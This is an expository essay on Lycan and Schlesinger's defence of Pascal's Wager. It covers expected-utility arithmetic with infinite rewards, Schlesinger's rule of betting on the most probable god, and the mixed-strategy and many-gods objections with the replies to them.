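# Lycan and Schlesinger's Defence of Pascal's Wager in "You Bet Your Life"

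## Pascal's Wager and the 1989 essay

Pascal's Wager is an argument that a person should bet on God because the possible reward is infinite and the stake is finite. Blaise Pascal (1623–1662), a French mathematician and one of the founders of probability theory, left it in the notes that became his *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). He asked what a sensible person should do while God's existence remains an open question, rather than trying to prove that God exists. In "You Bet Your Life: Pascal's Wager Defended" (1989), the philosophers William Lycan and George Schlesinger argued that the bet is prudent even for someone who thinks God's existence improbable.

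The idea behind the wager is older than Pascal. Franklin (2018), in *Pascal's Wager and the Origins of Decision Theory*, finds it in the Christian writer Arnobius, who argued around the year 300 that of two uncertain things, it is more rational to believe the one that brings some hope. In 1638 the English theologian William Chillingworth compared religion to spending a penny on a slim chance of a hundred thousand pounds. Pascal's contribution was to treat the choice as a calculation.

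### The value of a bet

The calculation belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice, and a small bet on a coin is enough to show it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* has a game that costs $1 to play. If a fair coin lands heads, the player receives $3; if it lands tails, nothing. After the entry fee, then, the player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, so for someone who values money at its face value, playing comes to

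(1/2 × 2) + (1/2 × −1) = 1/2.

Not playing has an expected utility of 0, and the usual rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, so the player should play. Fifty cents is the average gain per toss over a long run, not the amount any single toss pays. If the prize were cut to $2, the expected utility of playing would drop to 0 and the rule would permit either choice.

Lycan and Schlesinger write the value of a bet more compactly, as (probability × payoff) − cost. For the coin game this gives (1/2 × 3) − 1, which is again 1/2. The whole entry fee is subtracted because the bettor pays it whichever way the coin falls. The probability is the bettor's credence, or degree of confidence in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1.

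A big enough payoff can make up for a very low credence. Suppose a bettor gives up 20 units of whatever they value for a chance at a million. The bet is worth taking if the probability of winning is above one in 50,000. If the payoff is a billion, the probability only has to be above one in 50 million. The break-even probability is the amount given up divided by the payoff, so it approaches zero as the payoff grows.

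### The decision table

Pascal came to the infinite payoff by stages. He began with an argument that needs no probabilities: "If you gain, you gain all; if you lose, you lose nothing." If so, betting on God could never turn out worse than the alternative, and might turn out far better. But he had an imagined opponent reply, "I may perhaps wager too much". The objection is fair, because a religious life takes up time and rules out some pleasures, and if there is no God the believer has given these up for nothing. Pascal then supposed that the chances were even, as with a coin, and argued that someone who has to play should stake one life for a prize of three. The philosopher Ian Hacking, who separated these arguments from one another in 1972, called the assumption of even chances "a monstrous premiss", and Pascal's final argument does not need it.

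That last version is the one philosophers usually mean by "Pascal's Wager". In its standard form it has this table, where f₁, f₂ and f₃ stand for finite values of any size:

| | God exists | God does not exist |
|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ |
| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ |

The top left cell is salvation. The value f₁ belongs to someone who lived religiously in a world without God, f₃ to an unbeliever who was right, and f₂ to an unbeliever who was wrong. Let p be the bettor's credence that God exists. The expected utilities are then

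- wagering for God: (p × ∞) + ((1 − p) × f₁) = ∞
- wagering against God: (p × f₂) + ((1 − p) × f₃), which is some finite number.

The first result holds because infinity multiplied by any positive real number is still infinity, and so is infinity plus or minus any finite number. In Lycan and Schlesinger's formula, the expected payoff is therefore infinite whether p is a half or one in a trillion, and whether f₁ represents a contented life or a wretched one.

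The argument does not apply to two kinds of credence. If a person's credence in God is exactly 0, the expected utility of belief has no infinite term, because the infinite reward is multiplied by 0. The argument also does not apply if the credence is infinitesimal, meaning greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number, which is why statements of the Wager specify a "positive finite" probability.

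The table above does not include a threat of hell, although many people remember the Wager as one. Some interpreters put negative infinity in the bottom left cell, but Pascal's text gives some support to a finite value, because he wrote that God's justice to the outcast is less vast than his mercy to the elect. The choice does not affect the conclusion because, as Jackson points out in *Pascal's Wager for Christianity*, either an infinite heaven or an infinite hell is enough by itself to make wagering for God the better bet.

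Oppy (1991), in *On Rescher On Pascal's Wager*, lists five claims that a defender of the Wager must show to be reasonable: that the bet is worth an infinite amount if God exists, that God's existence has a finite probability, that the traditional Christian God and a universe without deities are the only two options, that one should always maximise expected utility, and that theoretical considerations cannot settle whether God exists. The last is easier to defend than it may seem, because the evidence may weigh heavily against God's existence so long as it leaves the probability above zero. The infinite value and the restriction to two options are much harder to defend, and most criticism of the Wager concerns them.

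### What the bettor chooses

Saka, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager about God*, gives the example of someone who offers a thousand dollars to anyone who will believe that the sky is green. The money is a prudential reason, a reason to believe something because believing it benefits the person, whether or not it is true. It is not evidence about the colour of the sky. Pascal's infinite reward is also a prudential reason, so a person who accepts the Wager should be exactly as confident that God exists as before. According to Jackson, anyone who classes the Wager with the arguments for God's existence mistakes its aim.

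The green sky example also illustrates an old objection to the Wager. Hardly anyone could collect the thousand dollars for believing that the sky is green, because people cannot believe things just by deciding to. If belief in God is no different, the Wager recommends something that nobody can do.

Pascal anticipated this. He advised unbelievers who want to believe to copy people who had once been in the same position, and *Pascal on Selfcaused Belief* gives his examples of "taking the holy water, having masses said". He wrote that this would naturally bring belief. Wagering for God therefore means taking up the practices and way of life that tend to produce belief in God, and a person can choose those. This is a long undertaking, so someone who prays for a week and then gives up has not made the bet Pascal had in mind.

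Saka extends the reply by questioning whether belief is special in this respect. Nobody gets to school just by deciding to be there. A person has to wake up in time, dress and walk, and even then something may go wrong. Becoming a doctor and marrying by thirty are like this too. In each case a person controls the small steps and hopes for the result. Someone who wants to believe in God can join a devout community, pray, and read books that argue for one side. These steps may fail, but Saka holds that coming to believe differs from wiggling a toe in how likely it is to succeed, not in logical kind.

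The possibility of failure does little harm to the arithmetic. If the reward goes only to those who end up believing, the bettor should multiply the credence that God exists by the chance that the practices will take hold. A credence of one in a thousand and a one-in-ten chance of coming to believe give one in ten thousand, and one ten-thousandth of infinity is infinity. (The ease with which this works ought to make a reader a little uneasy, and critics have made a good deal of it.)

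Scholars disagree about how Pascal understood the practices. Franklin stresses that Pascal's conclusion concerns action alone, and denies that the masses and holy water were meant to talk oneself gradually into belief. Pascal sided with the Jansenists, a strict Catholic movement that held faith to be an undeserved gift of God, and on Franklin's reading the most a person can do is clear away obstacles to grace. Pascal's remark that the practices will "naturally" make a person believe fits poorly with that reading. Jackson, a present-day defender of the wager, distinguishes a wager on belief, in which a person tries to come to believe, from a wager on acceptance, in which a person commits to acting as if God exists. The complaint about choosing beliefs does not apply to the acceptance version, and the practices answer it for the belief version.

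Another worry is that the whole procedure is disreputable. Pascal added that the practices would "deaden your acuteness", and a reading list chosen to favour one side sounds like a way to deceive oneself. Groothuis, in *Wagering Belief*, takes up the charge that Pascal was recommending religious brainwashing and replies that habituation may be a legitimate way to gain new understanding. That is plausible for some things a person could learn about religious life only by living it, but much less plausible for the one-sided reading. In any case, the appeal to practices settles only whether a person *can* come to believe by these means, not whether a person *should*.

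### The essay and its authors

Lycan is best known for his work on the mind and language. He taught at Ohio State University from 1970 to 1982 and then at the University of North Carolina until 2016. His books include *Consciousness* (1987) and a widely used introduction to the philosophy of language. Schlesinger, his colleague at North Carolina, wrote on the philosophy of science and religion and had discussed the Wager in print as early as 1977.

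"You Bet Your Life" started as a talk. According to Lycan's *Vita* (2020), the Graduate Philosophy Club at North Carolina heard a "rudimentary version" in November 1984, and Lycan gave his half as the keynote at an undergraduate conference at Ohio State the following April. The essay first appeared in the seventh edition of *Reason and Responsibility* (pp. 80–90), Joel Feinberg's anthology for philosophy students. Lycan dates that edition 1988, although most scholars cite the essay as 1989.

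R. Douglas Geivett and Brendan Sweetman also reprinted the essay in *Contemporary Perspectives on Religious Epistemology*, which bibliographies date to 1992 or 1993, and David Shatz included it in *Philosophy and Faith* in 2002. Feinberg kept it in the eighth, ninth and tenth editions of his own anthology. Many students could therefore meet the Wager through Lycan and Schlesinger, which may partly explain why Saka calls theirs the best known defence of Pascal.

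Schlesinger returned to the subject alone in "A Central Theistic Argument", his chapter in Jeff Jordan's collection *Gambling on God* (1994). Saka describes the chapter as a restatement of the joint essay, and critics often discuss the two together. But when a critic cites only the 1994 chapter, the argument is Schlesinger's alone unless something else indicates that the joint essay also contained it.

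Several philosophers wrote about the Wager in the years just before Lycan and Schlesinger's 1989 essay. Geoffrey Brown published "A Defence of Pascal's Wager" in 1984. In his 1985 book *Pascal's Wager*, Nicholas Rescher took Pascal to be addressing the self-centred "man of the world" rather than every unbeliever. Thomas Morris's "Pascalian Wagering" appeared in 1986, as did a three-page note by Anthony Duff attacking the use of infinite utilities. Morris, in later work, had in mind a person whose evidence for and against God is equally balanced, whereas Lycan and Schlesinger addressed people who think the evidence is against God's existence, a larger audience and a harder one to persuade.

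Interest in their essay has lasted. Green and Michel's (2024) collection of critical studies of Lycan's work, *William Lycan on Mind, Meaning, and Method*, is mostly about mind, language and philosophical method, but it also includes a chapter called "Pascal's Wager Revisited" and Lycan's replies to the contributors.

Lycan and Schlesinger consider three objections. The first is that infinite rewards make every act equally good, since even a mixed strategy, such as letting a coin decide whether to wager for God, has infinite expected utility. Schlesinger answers that among bets with infinite expected utility, one should take the bet most likely to win. The second, the many-gods objection, is that the same reasoning supports belief in any god who offers an infinite reward, including gods who exclude one another. In *Betting on God*, Armour-Garb (1999) describes their answer as an attempt to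 choose among gods by the methods of empirical science, and argues that it fails. The third objection comes from evidentialism, the view that beliefs should be based on evidence alone, not on the benefits of holding them.

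## Infinite rewards and the rule of betting on the most probable

The Wager works for very small credences because a small fraction of infinity is still infinity. In 1983 the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey noticed that an act with a 0.99 chance of heaven and an act with a 0.01 chance therefore both have infinite expected utility. The theory ranks them as tied for best, although anyone would strongly prefer the 0.99 chance. Duff's 1986 note turned this into an objection to the Wager, which Hájek developed at length in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003).

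### The coin toss

Hájek grants Pascal every premise and then describes someone who tosses a fair coin, wagers for God if it lands heads, and wagers against God if it lands tails. The expected utility of this mixed strategy is

(1/2 × ∞) + (1/2 × a finite number) = ∞,

which is also the expected utility of wagering for God outright. Someone who wagers for God only if a die lands six does equally well by this measure, because a sixth of infinity is infinity. So does someone who waits to win a lottery first. Pascal needs one act to have the highest expected utility, and here a great many acts share first place.

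A defender might object that Pascal offered only two options, and tossing a coin was not one of them. Hájek answers that decision theorists ordinarily assume that anyone who can choose either act can also choose a mixture of the two. He also thinks it matters little whether we call the argument invalid or say that its table omits some options, since it is unsound either way.

Duff's version does not need a coin, because nobody can be certain of never coming to believe in God. Duff concluded that "every course of action has an infinite expected value". Someone who decides to forget about the Wager and have a beer (Hájek's example) may still end up religious, and so may a devil worshipper. Hájek supports the point with regularity, the principle that a rational person gives probability zero only to contradictions. Some defenders of the Wager reject that principle. Jordan (1998), in *Pascal's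 wager revisited*, argues that a woman may reasonably give probability zero to the claim that she never had parents, although it is logically possible. But people do convert, sometimes to their own surprise, and it is hard to see how anyone could put the chance of their own conversion at exactly zero.

In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, a recent survey of the Wager's decision theory, Hájek and Jackson point out that Pascal's premises still rule out wagering against God with no chance of ending up wagering for him. But if Duff is right, nobody ever does that. Hájek concludes that infinite utilities, used in this way, would make all decisions equally good and practical reasoning useless.

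### Schlesinger's tie-breaker

Schlesinger's answer is to add a rule for ties. When expected utilities are infinite, he wrote, "the criterion for choosing the outcome to bet on is its probability". Suppose a bettor gives god A a probability of 0.02 and god B a probability of 0.01. Each god offers the same infinite reward, and only to its own followers. The bettor can bet on A, bet on B, or toss a fair coin and bet on A if it lands heads. The chances of winning are

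- betting on A: 0.02
- betting on B: 0.01
- tossing a coin over A: 1/2 × 0.02 = 0.01.

All three have infinite expected utility, and the tie-breaker picks A. The tie-breaker also deals with Duff's beer drinker, since having a beer is much less likely to lead to salvation than deliberately taking up a religious life.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the rule from page 90 of Schlesinger's 1994 chapter, where he uses it to answer the many-gods objection. Seven pages later, in a passage that Hájek quotes, Schlesinger answers Duff by advising the bettor to "try and increase the probability of obtaining the prospective prize". The encyclopedia cites the 1989 essay for a separate argument, that one kind of god is more probable than its rivals. That argument needs a rule like Schlesinger's, because extra probability adds nothing to an expected utility that is already infinite.

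The idea was in circulation before 1994. Golding (1996), reviewing Jordan's collection *Gambling on God*, in which the chapter appeared, says that Schlesinger based the chapter largely on older material and that Jordan had taken the same position in a 1991 article. The explicit rule is therefore best credited to Schlesinger in 1994, and the assumption behind it to the joint essay.

### The case for the rule

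The best argument for the rule starts from finite prizes. If two bets have probabilities p₁ and p₂ of winning a prize worth V, the difference between their expected payoffs is

(p₁ − p₂) × V.

In the example, betting on A is better than betting on B by 0.01 × V. That is 10 units for a prize of 1,000, and 10,000 units for a prize of a million. The reason to prefer A gets stronger as V grows, so it would be very odd if it vanished when the prize became infinite.

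A large enough V outweighs any finite extra burden of following A rather than B. If that burden is 50 units, A is still the better bet once V is above 50/0.01, or 5,000.

Judgements about particular cases also support betting on the most probable option. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal’s Wager* (2019), imagine two heavens that are equally happy at every moment and last for ever. A person who chooses the first has a 0.000001 probability of getting in, and a person who chooses the second has a 0.999999 probability. Anyone who does not get in ceases to exist. Nobody would be indifferent between the two. Hájek and Jackson add that probability ought to matter more when the stakes are infinite than when they are finite.

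This argument doesn't prove the rule, because what holds for every finite prize may not hold for an infinite one. For example, adding 1 makes any finite number bigger but leaves Pascal's infinity unchanged. The argument does shift the burden of proof to anyone who says that the coin toss is as good as betting on A, since they have to explain why an infinite prize should make people indifferent to their chances of winning it.

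### Problems for the rule

The rule supplements expected utility theory, which does not imply it. Jordan shows that an infinite prize brings two of the theory's standard requirements into conflict. Under the monotonicity axiom, a person should prefer the gamble with the better chance of the better prize. The theory also requires indifference between gambles with equal expected utility. With an infinite prize, the 0.02 bet and the 0.01 bet have equal expected utility, so the bettor has to violate one of these requirements. Schlesinger in effect keeps monotonicity and gives up the indifference requirement.

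An infinite reward also conflicts with the continuity axiom, which Hájek and Jackson explain with a dial. Suppose someone prefers salvation to $1 and $1 to nothing. The dial sets the chance of getting salvation instead of nothing, and continuity requires some setting at which the gamble is exactly as good as the dollar. If salvation is infinitely valuable, there is no such setting, because the gamble is better than the dollar at every chance above zero and worse at zero. The tie-breaker does not help, because it only ranks the infinite prospects against one another.

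Hájek calls Schlesinger's principle plausible at first sight, agrees that it excludes every mixed strategy, and says that Pascal "might have done well to adopt it". He objects only that Pascal never did, so the Wager as Pascal left it remains invalid. This is a fair criticism of Pascal, but it does little damage to Lycan and Schlesinger, who can list the rule among their premises and defend the longer argument.

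Hájek and Jackson raise a harder question about what the bettor's options are. Wagering for God takes years and may fail, so a person deciding today cannot choose to have done it. If the options are trying to wager, intending to wager and so on, the rule recommends whichever has the best chance of success, though it may not be obvious which one does. It also recommends sacrificing any finite amount of earthly happiness for the smallest improvement in that chance. A bettor who could raise the probability of salvation from 0.02 to 0.0201 by giving up every comfort in life would have to do so.

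In other cases the rule doesn't settle which bet to make. If A's followers accepted converts only by coin toss, betting on A would have a 0.01 chance of winning, the same as betting on B. The rule also goes wrong when infinite rewards differ in worth. Jackson and Rogers compare an eternity of moderate happiness, like a decent meal repeated for ever, with an eternity of ecstasy. Suppose each moment in B's heaven is three times as happy as in A's. B then looks like the better bet, since 0.01 × 3 is more than 0.02, but the rule still favours A because A is more probable.

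Golding's suspicion is more general. If multiplying by infinity gives silly answers when we compare two infinite prospects, perhaps nobody should trust it when we compare an infinite prospect with a finite one, which is the comparison the Wager depends on. Schlesinger can reply with the argument from finite prizes, because for a large enough V it favours A over both B and no bet at all. But anyone persuaded by that argument may wonder why the prize has to be infinite. Jordan advises defenders of the Wager to argue from a finite utility instead.

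Golding reports that Schlesinger also replied to Duff that the afterlife may hold extra benefits for people who pursued belief but not for those who stumbled into it. Golding objects that if finite differences in the afterlife count, then so do the finite sacrifices of a religious life, which Pascal brought in infinity to make irrelevant. Schlesinger could answer that the extra benefits also last for ever, but he would then need a way to compare infinite rewards, which the tie-breaker does not supply.

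### Tossing the coin again

Bradley Monton tried in 2011 to answer the objection without any new rule, in an exchange set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia. If the coin lands tails, Monton argues, the unbeliever's prospects are finite again, and whatever made it reasonable to toss the coin the first time makes it reasonable to toss it again. The chance of ten tails in a row is 1 in 1,024, and over an endless series of tosses the coin will land heads at some point with probability 1. The unbeliever then wagers for God, a choice Monton assumes is irreversible.

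Robertson replied in 2012 that some series of gambles do not lead there. Imagine rolling a four-sided die, then a nine-sided die, then a sixteen-sided die and so on, and wagering for God as soon as one of them lands on 1. The chance of never wagering for God is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …

After three rolls this comes to 5/8, and it falls towards 1/2 without going below it. So half of the people who followed this plan would never wager for God.

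Easwaran and Monton answered that an idealised person could complete Robertson's whole series in an arbitrarily short time and would then have to roll again. They proved that with uncountably many rolls, each with some chance of success, the person wagers for God with probability 1. No real person can roll a die uncountably many times, but they claim that real people should do straight away what their idealised selves would end up doing.

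The mathematics is sound, but the starting point is open to doubt. Hájek had already considered the coin that lands the "wrong" way, and he denied that the person's expected utility changes. If Duff is right, whatever the person does after tails has some chance of ending in belief, so its expected utility is still infinite and the person need not toss again. The person may also die before repeated attempts succeed. Someone who rolled a million-sided die every day for fifty years would have less than a 2 per cent chance of ever wagering for God. The obvious objection to that plan is Schlesinger's, that the chance is so low.

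### Repairing the arithmetic

Other philosophers have tried to change how the theory handles infinite value, so that the bets never tie. Paul Bartha (2007) proposed utility ratios, which measure options against each other instead of giving each a separate number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, one option is better than another if the ratio of the first to the second exceeds 1. The ratio of a 0.02 chance of heaven to a 0.01 chance of the same heaven is 2, so A beats both B and the coin toss. Either chance is infinitely better than any finite good, which preserves Pascal's result.

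Jackson and Rogers reach a similar answer by separating how good heaven is at each moment from how long it lasts. They assume that nobody can enjoy infinite happiness at once. If each day in heaven is worth u, then after t days the bet on A has an expected payoff of 0.02 × u × t and the bet on B has 0.01 × u × t. Both grow without limit, but A's expected payoff stays twice B's, so finite goods affect the choice only when the infinite ones are equal.

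Hájek's 2003 article contains four valid versions of the Wager, and he added others in 2018. One replaces ∞ with ω, an infinite number from John Conway's system of surreal numbers. Half of ω is smaller than ω, so the three bets in the example are worth 0.02ω, 0.01ω and 0.01ω, plus or minus a finite amount. Another version scores each option separately for heavenly and earthly value and uses earthly value only to break ties in heavenly value. A third takes the average happiness per unit of time over an endless future, so happiness before death adds nothing to the average.

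The last of the four uses a finite reward. At any time, only a finite number of people will ever have lived, so among those who give God's existence a positive, non-infinitesimal probability, there is a lowest credence. Heaven only has to be valuable enough to make wagering worthwhile for the person with that credence. If it were one in a trillion and a religious life meant giving up 20 units of value, any heaven worth more than 20 trillion units would be enough. Tossing a coin to decide whether to wager would then be worth less than wagering outright, because it averages the better option with a worse one.

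The methods differ in what they recommend when the example changes:

| | A or B, equal heavens | B or a coin toss over A, equal heavens | A or B, if B's heaven is three times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's ∞ | tie | tie | tie |
| Schlesinger's rule | A | tie | A |
| Jackson and Rogers | A | finite goods decide | B |
| Hájek: surreal numbers | A | finite goods decide | B |
| Hájek: heavenly and earthly value | A | earthly goods decide | B |
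| Hájek: long-run average | A | tie | B |
| Hájek: large finite reward | A | finite goods decide | B |

If the choice depends on finite goods, the coin toss may well be better than B, because it offers the same chance of heaven and half the time the bettor avoids the burdens of a religious life.

Hájek thinks his own versions fail for a different reason. Pascal held that salvation is the best thing possible and that adding one to infinity makes no difference. But ω + 1 is greater than ω, and ω² is far greater, so a heaven worth ω is not close to the best conceivable. Hájek sees no way for a value to shrink when halved without also growing when something is added to it. He is not satisfied by the suggestion that human beings can enjoy only so much happiness, because God could have made them able to enjoy more.

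Jackson and Rogers would rather give up the claim that salvation is the best thing possible than say that a 0.1 chance of it is as good as a 0.9 chance. Sylvia Wenmackers (2018), whom Hájek and Jackson cite, observes that larger numbers on the scale need not correspond to any real reward. That seems right, since a tape measure can be longer than anything there is to measure. Still, the problem is especially awkward for Schlesinger because, as Golding notes, he defended the principle of sufficient reason, on which there must be a reason why things are one way and not another. Hájek asks what reason God could have for making heaven worth ω instead of ω + 1.

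Schlesinger's rule breaks ties by a separate test, so it can leave the value of salvation at Pascal's ∞, which nothing can improve, and still rank A above the coin toss. Its critics tend to overlook this advantage. If salvation is the best thing possible, the case in the third column of the table cannot arise. However, the rule needs an extra premise, and it still gives no guidance when probabilities are equal.

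### A small credence in Pascal's premises

People who reject the Wager may still face this problem. Hájek has argued that it returns for anyone who gives Pascal's premises even a small credence, an argument the Stanford Encyclopedia calls "Pascal's Revenge". Suppose a sceptic thinks there is one chance in a thousand that Pascal described the decision correctly, with a reward of plain ∞. If Pascal was right, every act has infinite expected utility by Duff's argument. One-thousandth of infinity is still infinity, so every act also has infinite expected utility for the sceptic. Preferring ω to ∞ does not help unless the sceptic is completely certain that ∞ is the wrong value.

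The tie-breaker gives the sceptic a way to choose, but it would also determine every other decision. The sceptic would have to choose lunch by which meal made salvation slightly more likely, and taste would matter only if the chances were exactly equal.

Adding even a small credence in infinite punishment makes the expected utility ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. As worded, Schlesinger's rule covers only infinite expectations, so it does not apply. The argument from finite prizes suggests amending the rule so that a bettor subtracts the chance of hell from the chance of heaven before comparing acts, at least if heaven is as good as hell is bad. If heaven is worth V and hell −V, an act with a 0.02 chance of heaven and a 0.03 chance of hell has an expected utility of −0.01 × V, while an act with a 0.01 chance of heaven and no chance of hell has an expected utility of 0.01 × V.

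## Rival gods and the objection to believing for gain

Under Schlesinger's tie-breaker, a person choosing among several infinite rewards should bet on the most probable one. The rule doesn't help someone who has no idea which of the many possible gods is most probable. Denis Diderot stated the many-gods objection in 1746: "An Imam could reason just as well this way." J. L. Mackie (1982) added that the only church offering salvation might be that of the Mormons, or of the worshippers of Kali or Odin.

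James Cargile showed in 1966 that critics of the wager can invent rival gods instead of searching the world's religions for them. For each real number *x*, he imagined a god who prefers contemplating *x* to any other activity. Each god could reserve heaven for its own followers.

Cargile imagines a god for each real number. If at most one of these gods exists, nearly all of them must have a probability that is zero or infinitesimal. Fewer than ten can have a probability above 1/10, fewer than a thousand can have one above 1/1,000, and so on. Continuing in this way lists every god with a positive finite probability, and no list, even an endless one, can contain all the real numbers. The Wager does not apply to zero or infinitesimal credences. But a critic needs only one rival with a positive finite probability, and Cargile's method can supply that.

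### The god who prefers sceptics

The damage a rival god does to the Wager depends on whom that god rewards. In *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager*, Duncan starts with a god who saves only Christians and a god who saves only Muslims. Both religions then have infinite expected utility, while that of unbelief is only finite. Diderot's example of the imam therefore weakens the Wager's case for Catholicism without supporting atheism.

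A god who saves everyone would give unbelief an infinite expected utility too. Even so, Christians would win if either that god or the Christian-favouring god existed, while unbelievers would win only in the first case. The unbeliever needs a sceptic-favouring god, who saves people without religious belief and annihilates the rest. Jeff Jordan traces this reply to Leslie Stephen in 1898, and David Hume had already suggested that a god who took offence at human folly would spare only philosophical sceptics. With the sceptic-favouring god included, the table is symmetrical:

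| | Christian-favouring god | Muslim-favouring god | Sceptic-favouring god | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Become a Christian | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Become a Muslim | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Remain an unbeliever | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

The unbeliever only needs to think there is some chance that a god who favours sceptics exists. Believing in such a god would be self-defeating.

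Duncan calls an objection "ambitious" if it claims that any chance above zero is enough to defeat the Wager, and he thinks such objections fail. Like Jackson and Rogers, he thinks it absurd to be indifferent between a good chance and a poor chance of the same infinite prize. Any repair that ranks the good chance higher also makes the probabilities of the gods relevant. Duncan's own repair replaces ∞ with an arbitrarily large finite number, H. Christianity is then a better bet than unbelief exactly when

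p(Christian-favouring god) − p(sceptic-favouring god) > f/H,

where f is the expected worldly advantage of remaining an unbeliever. If f is 20 units and heaven is worth 20 trillion, Christianity needs a lead of just over one in a trillion. As H grows, the required lead shrinks towards nothing, so in practice the better bet is whichever god is more probable.

### Testimony

Lycan and Schlesinger reply to the many-gods objection in two steps. They first argue that even weak testimony makes the gods of established religions more probable than gods invented for the sake of argument. Many people have claimed some experience of the God of Abraham, for example, but nobody has claimed to experience an invented god such as one devoted to the square root of two.

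Very little testimony is needed to break a tie between two gods. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.01 in an established god and the same credence in an invented one. They think that the testimony people have actually given is 10 per cent more likely if the established god exists than if the invented one does. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising credences in the light of evidence, they should now consider the established god 10 per cent more probable than the invented one. Schlesinger's tie-breaker then favours the established god. In *Pascal's Wager Is A Possible Bet (But Not A Very Good One)*, Oppy (1996) objects that atheists and agnostics typically think they have no more reason, or "hardly any more", to believe in the traditional Christian God than in its rivals. But a bettor who follows Schlesinger's rule can accept "hardly any more", because the rule requires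 only that one god be more probable than the others.

However, people choose ways of life, and several gods may reward the same one. Suppose an established god has a probability of 0.01 and each of a thousand invented gods has a probability of 0.0001. The established god is a hundred times as probable as any one of the others. But if all the invented gods reward unbelief and at most one of them exists, an unbeliever has a 0.1 chance of being rewarded by one of them, ten times the chance of winning by joining the established religion. A critic cannot produce this result just by dividing one hypothesis into a thousand parts, since the parts share the original probability. Still, Lycan and Schlesinger have to compare the total probability on each side, not just show that each invented god is less likely than the established one.

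Duncan attacks the testimony itself. He grants that common sense makes a sceptic-favouring god extremely improbable and that no scripture supports one, but argues that a responsible person should not judge the Christian-favouring god any more probable. He points out that the Gospels are inconsistent in places, that non-eyewitnesses wrote them decades after the events, and that a fallible human process decided which texts entered the New Testament.

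These are reasons to think the testimony weak, and Lycan and Schlesinger's argument allows for weak testimony. To remove the Christian-favouring god's lead altogether, a critic would have to show that the testimony is no more likely if that god exists than if the sceptic-favouring god does. The critic could suggest that a god who wanted to reward careful doubters might arrange for some doubtful scriptures to test them. But this builds the needed evidence into the hypothesis, and anyone could protect any invented god in the same way.

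Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects attempts to limit the choice to traditional religions. His main target is Jordan, who dismisses outlandish gods because they have "no backing of tradition". In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Saka says that it is hard to tell a rule against "bizarre" hypotheses from emotional prejudice. He also cites Roy Sorensen's argument that it seems irrational to ignore an admitted possibility, however unlikely, when the stakes are high enough. This is a good objection to excluding gods from the decision table at the outset, but it is much less effective against "You Bet Your Life", whose argument from testimony can keep every god in the table and rank the invented ones lower.

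Franklin defends a narrower version of the Wager. He says Pascal was addressing men of the world in Paris in 1660, for whom only Catholicism and atheism had any real probability. Saka replied in 2018 that Pascal's peers knew about Judaism, Islam, Greek and Roman paganism and several kinds of Protestantism, and could easily have imagined more. But people can know about a religion without giving it a positive credence, so Franklin may be right about some Parisians. Lycan and Schlesinger could not have used this defence, because they were writing for students in the 1980s.

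### The simplest god

Testimony is less useful for choosing among the established religions, because each of them has some, so Lycan and Schlesinger turn to simplicity. A scientist with a dozen measurements that lie along a straight line could draw endlessly many curves that fit them equally well, but chooses the line because it is the simplest. In the same way, they argue, a bettor should favour the God of Anselm, the eleventh-century theologian who described God as the greatest conceivable being.

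Lycan and Schlesinger say that "absolutely perfect" is "theologically unique" because it implies all the other predicates that believers traditionally apply to God (p. 104, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Someone who calls God absolutely perfect doesn't need to add that God is all-powerful, all-knowing and good. A lesser god requires more description. If its power is limited, for example, the believer has to say where the limit lies, and there seems to be no reason for it to lie in one place rather than another.

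However, a short description does not make a hypothesis simple. The philosopher Nelson Goodman coined the word "grue" for things that are examined before some future date and found to be green, and for all other things that are blue. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, but nobody concludes that emeralds first examined after that date will be blue.

A critic could just as easily coin a single word for a god who has three arms and likes prime numbers, so Lycan and Schlesinger need perfection to be simple in some deeper sense than having a short name. Also, if "absolutely perfect" implies "all-powerful", an absolutely perfect being cannot be more probable than an all-powerful one, because every case of the first is a case of the second. Their best answer is to compare complete hypotheses, such as a perfect god and an all-powerful but spiteful one, just as we compare a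 straight line with particular crooked curves. Simplicity may well be a good guide for choosing between such hypotheses, but its success with physical laws is only modest evidence that it works for gods.

Even if the simplicity argument shows that the most probable god is perfect, it doesn't show which religion worships that god. Jews, Christians and Muslims all describe God as perfect. They may even worship the same God, but the bettor would still have to find out what that God requires. Duncan argues more generally that anyone uncertain about God's existence should be just as uncertain about the conditions for salvation.

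A perfect god might save everyone. That possibility adds the same amount to every bet, so it gives no reason to prefer one over another. Suppose a god who saves everyone has a probability of 0.1, a god who saves only believers 0.02 and a god who saves only sceptics 0.01. The believer then has a 0.12 chance of heaven and the sceptic 0.11. Belief is still the better bet, but the argument from perfection adds nothing to its lead unless perfection makes a god more likely to reward belief than honest doubt. That is not obvious, since a perfect being would presumably care about honesty.

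In *Betting on God*, Armour-Garb rejects the appeal to simplicity but offers another solution to the many-gods problem. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the Wager does not have to favour a particular religion as long as it supports theism in general. Christians, Muslims and even devil worshippers can use it to conclude that they should believe in some supreme being. That belief would be enough if the true God accepted believers of every kind. But if each god saves only its own followers, someone who believes only in a supreme being wins nothing and still has to choose a religion.

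### Salvation without a god

Saka also objects that some religions offer salvation without a god. He describes a non-theistic form of Buddhism in which people attain nirvana if and only if they clear their minds. Thoughts of God would get in the way, so people who wagered for God would miss nirvana. Defenders of the wager cannot dismiss this Buddhism as an invention, because Buddhists have a long tradition and plenty of testimony. It also doesn't help to argue that a perfect god is simpler than an imperfect one, because this rival has no god.

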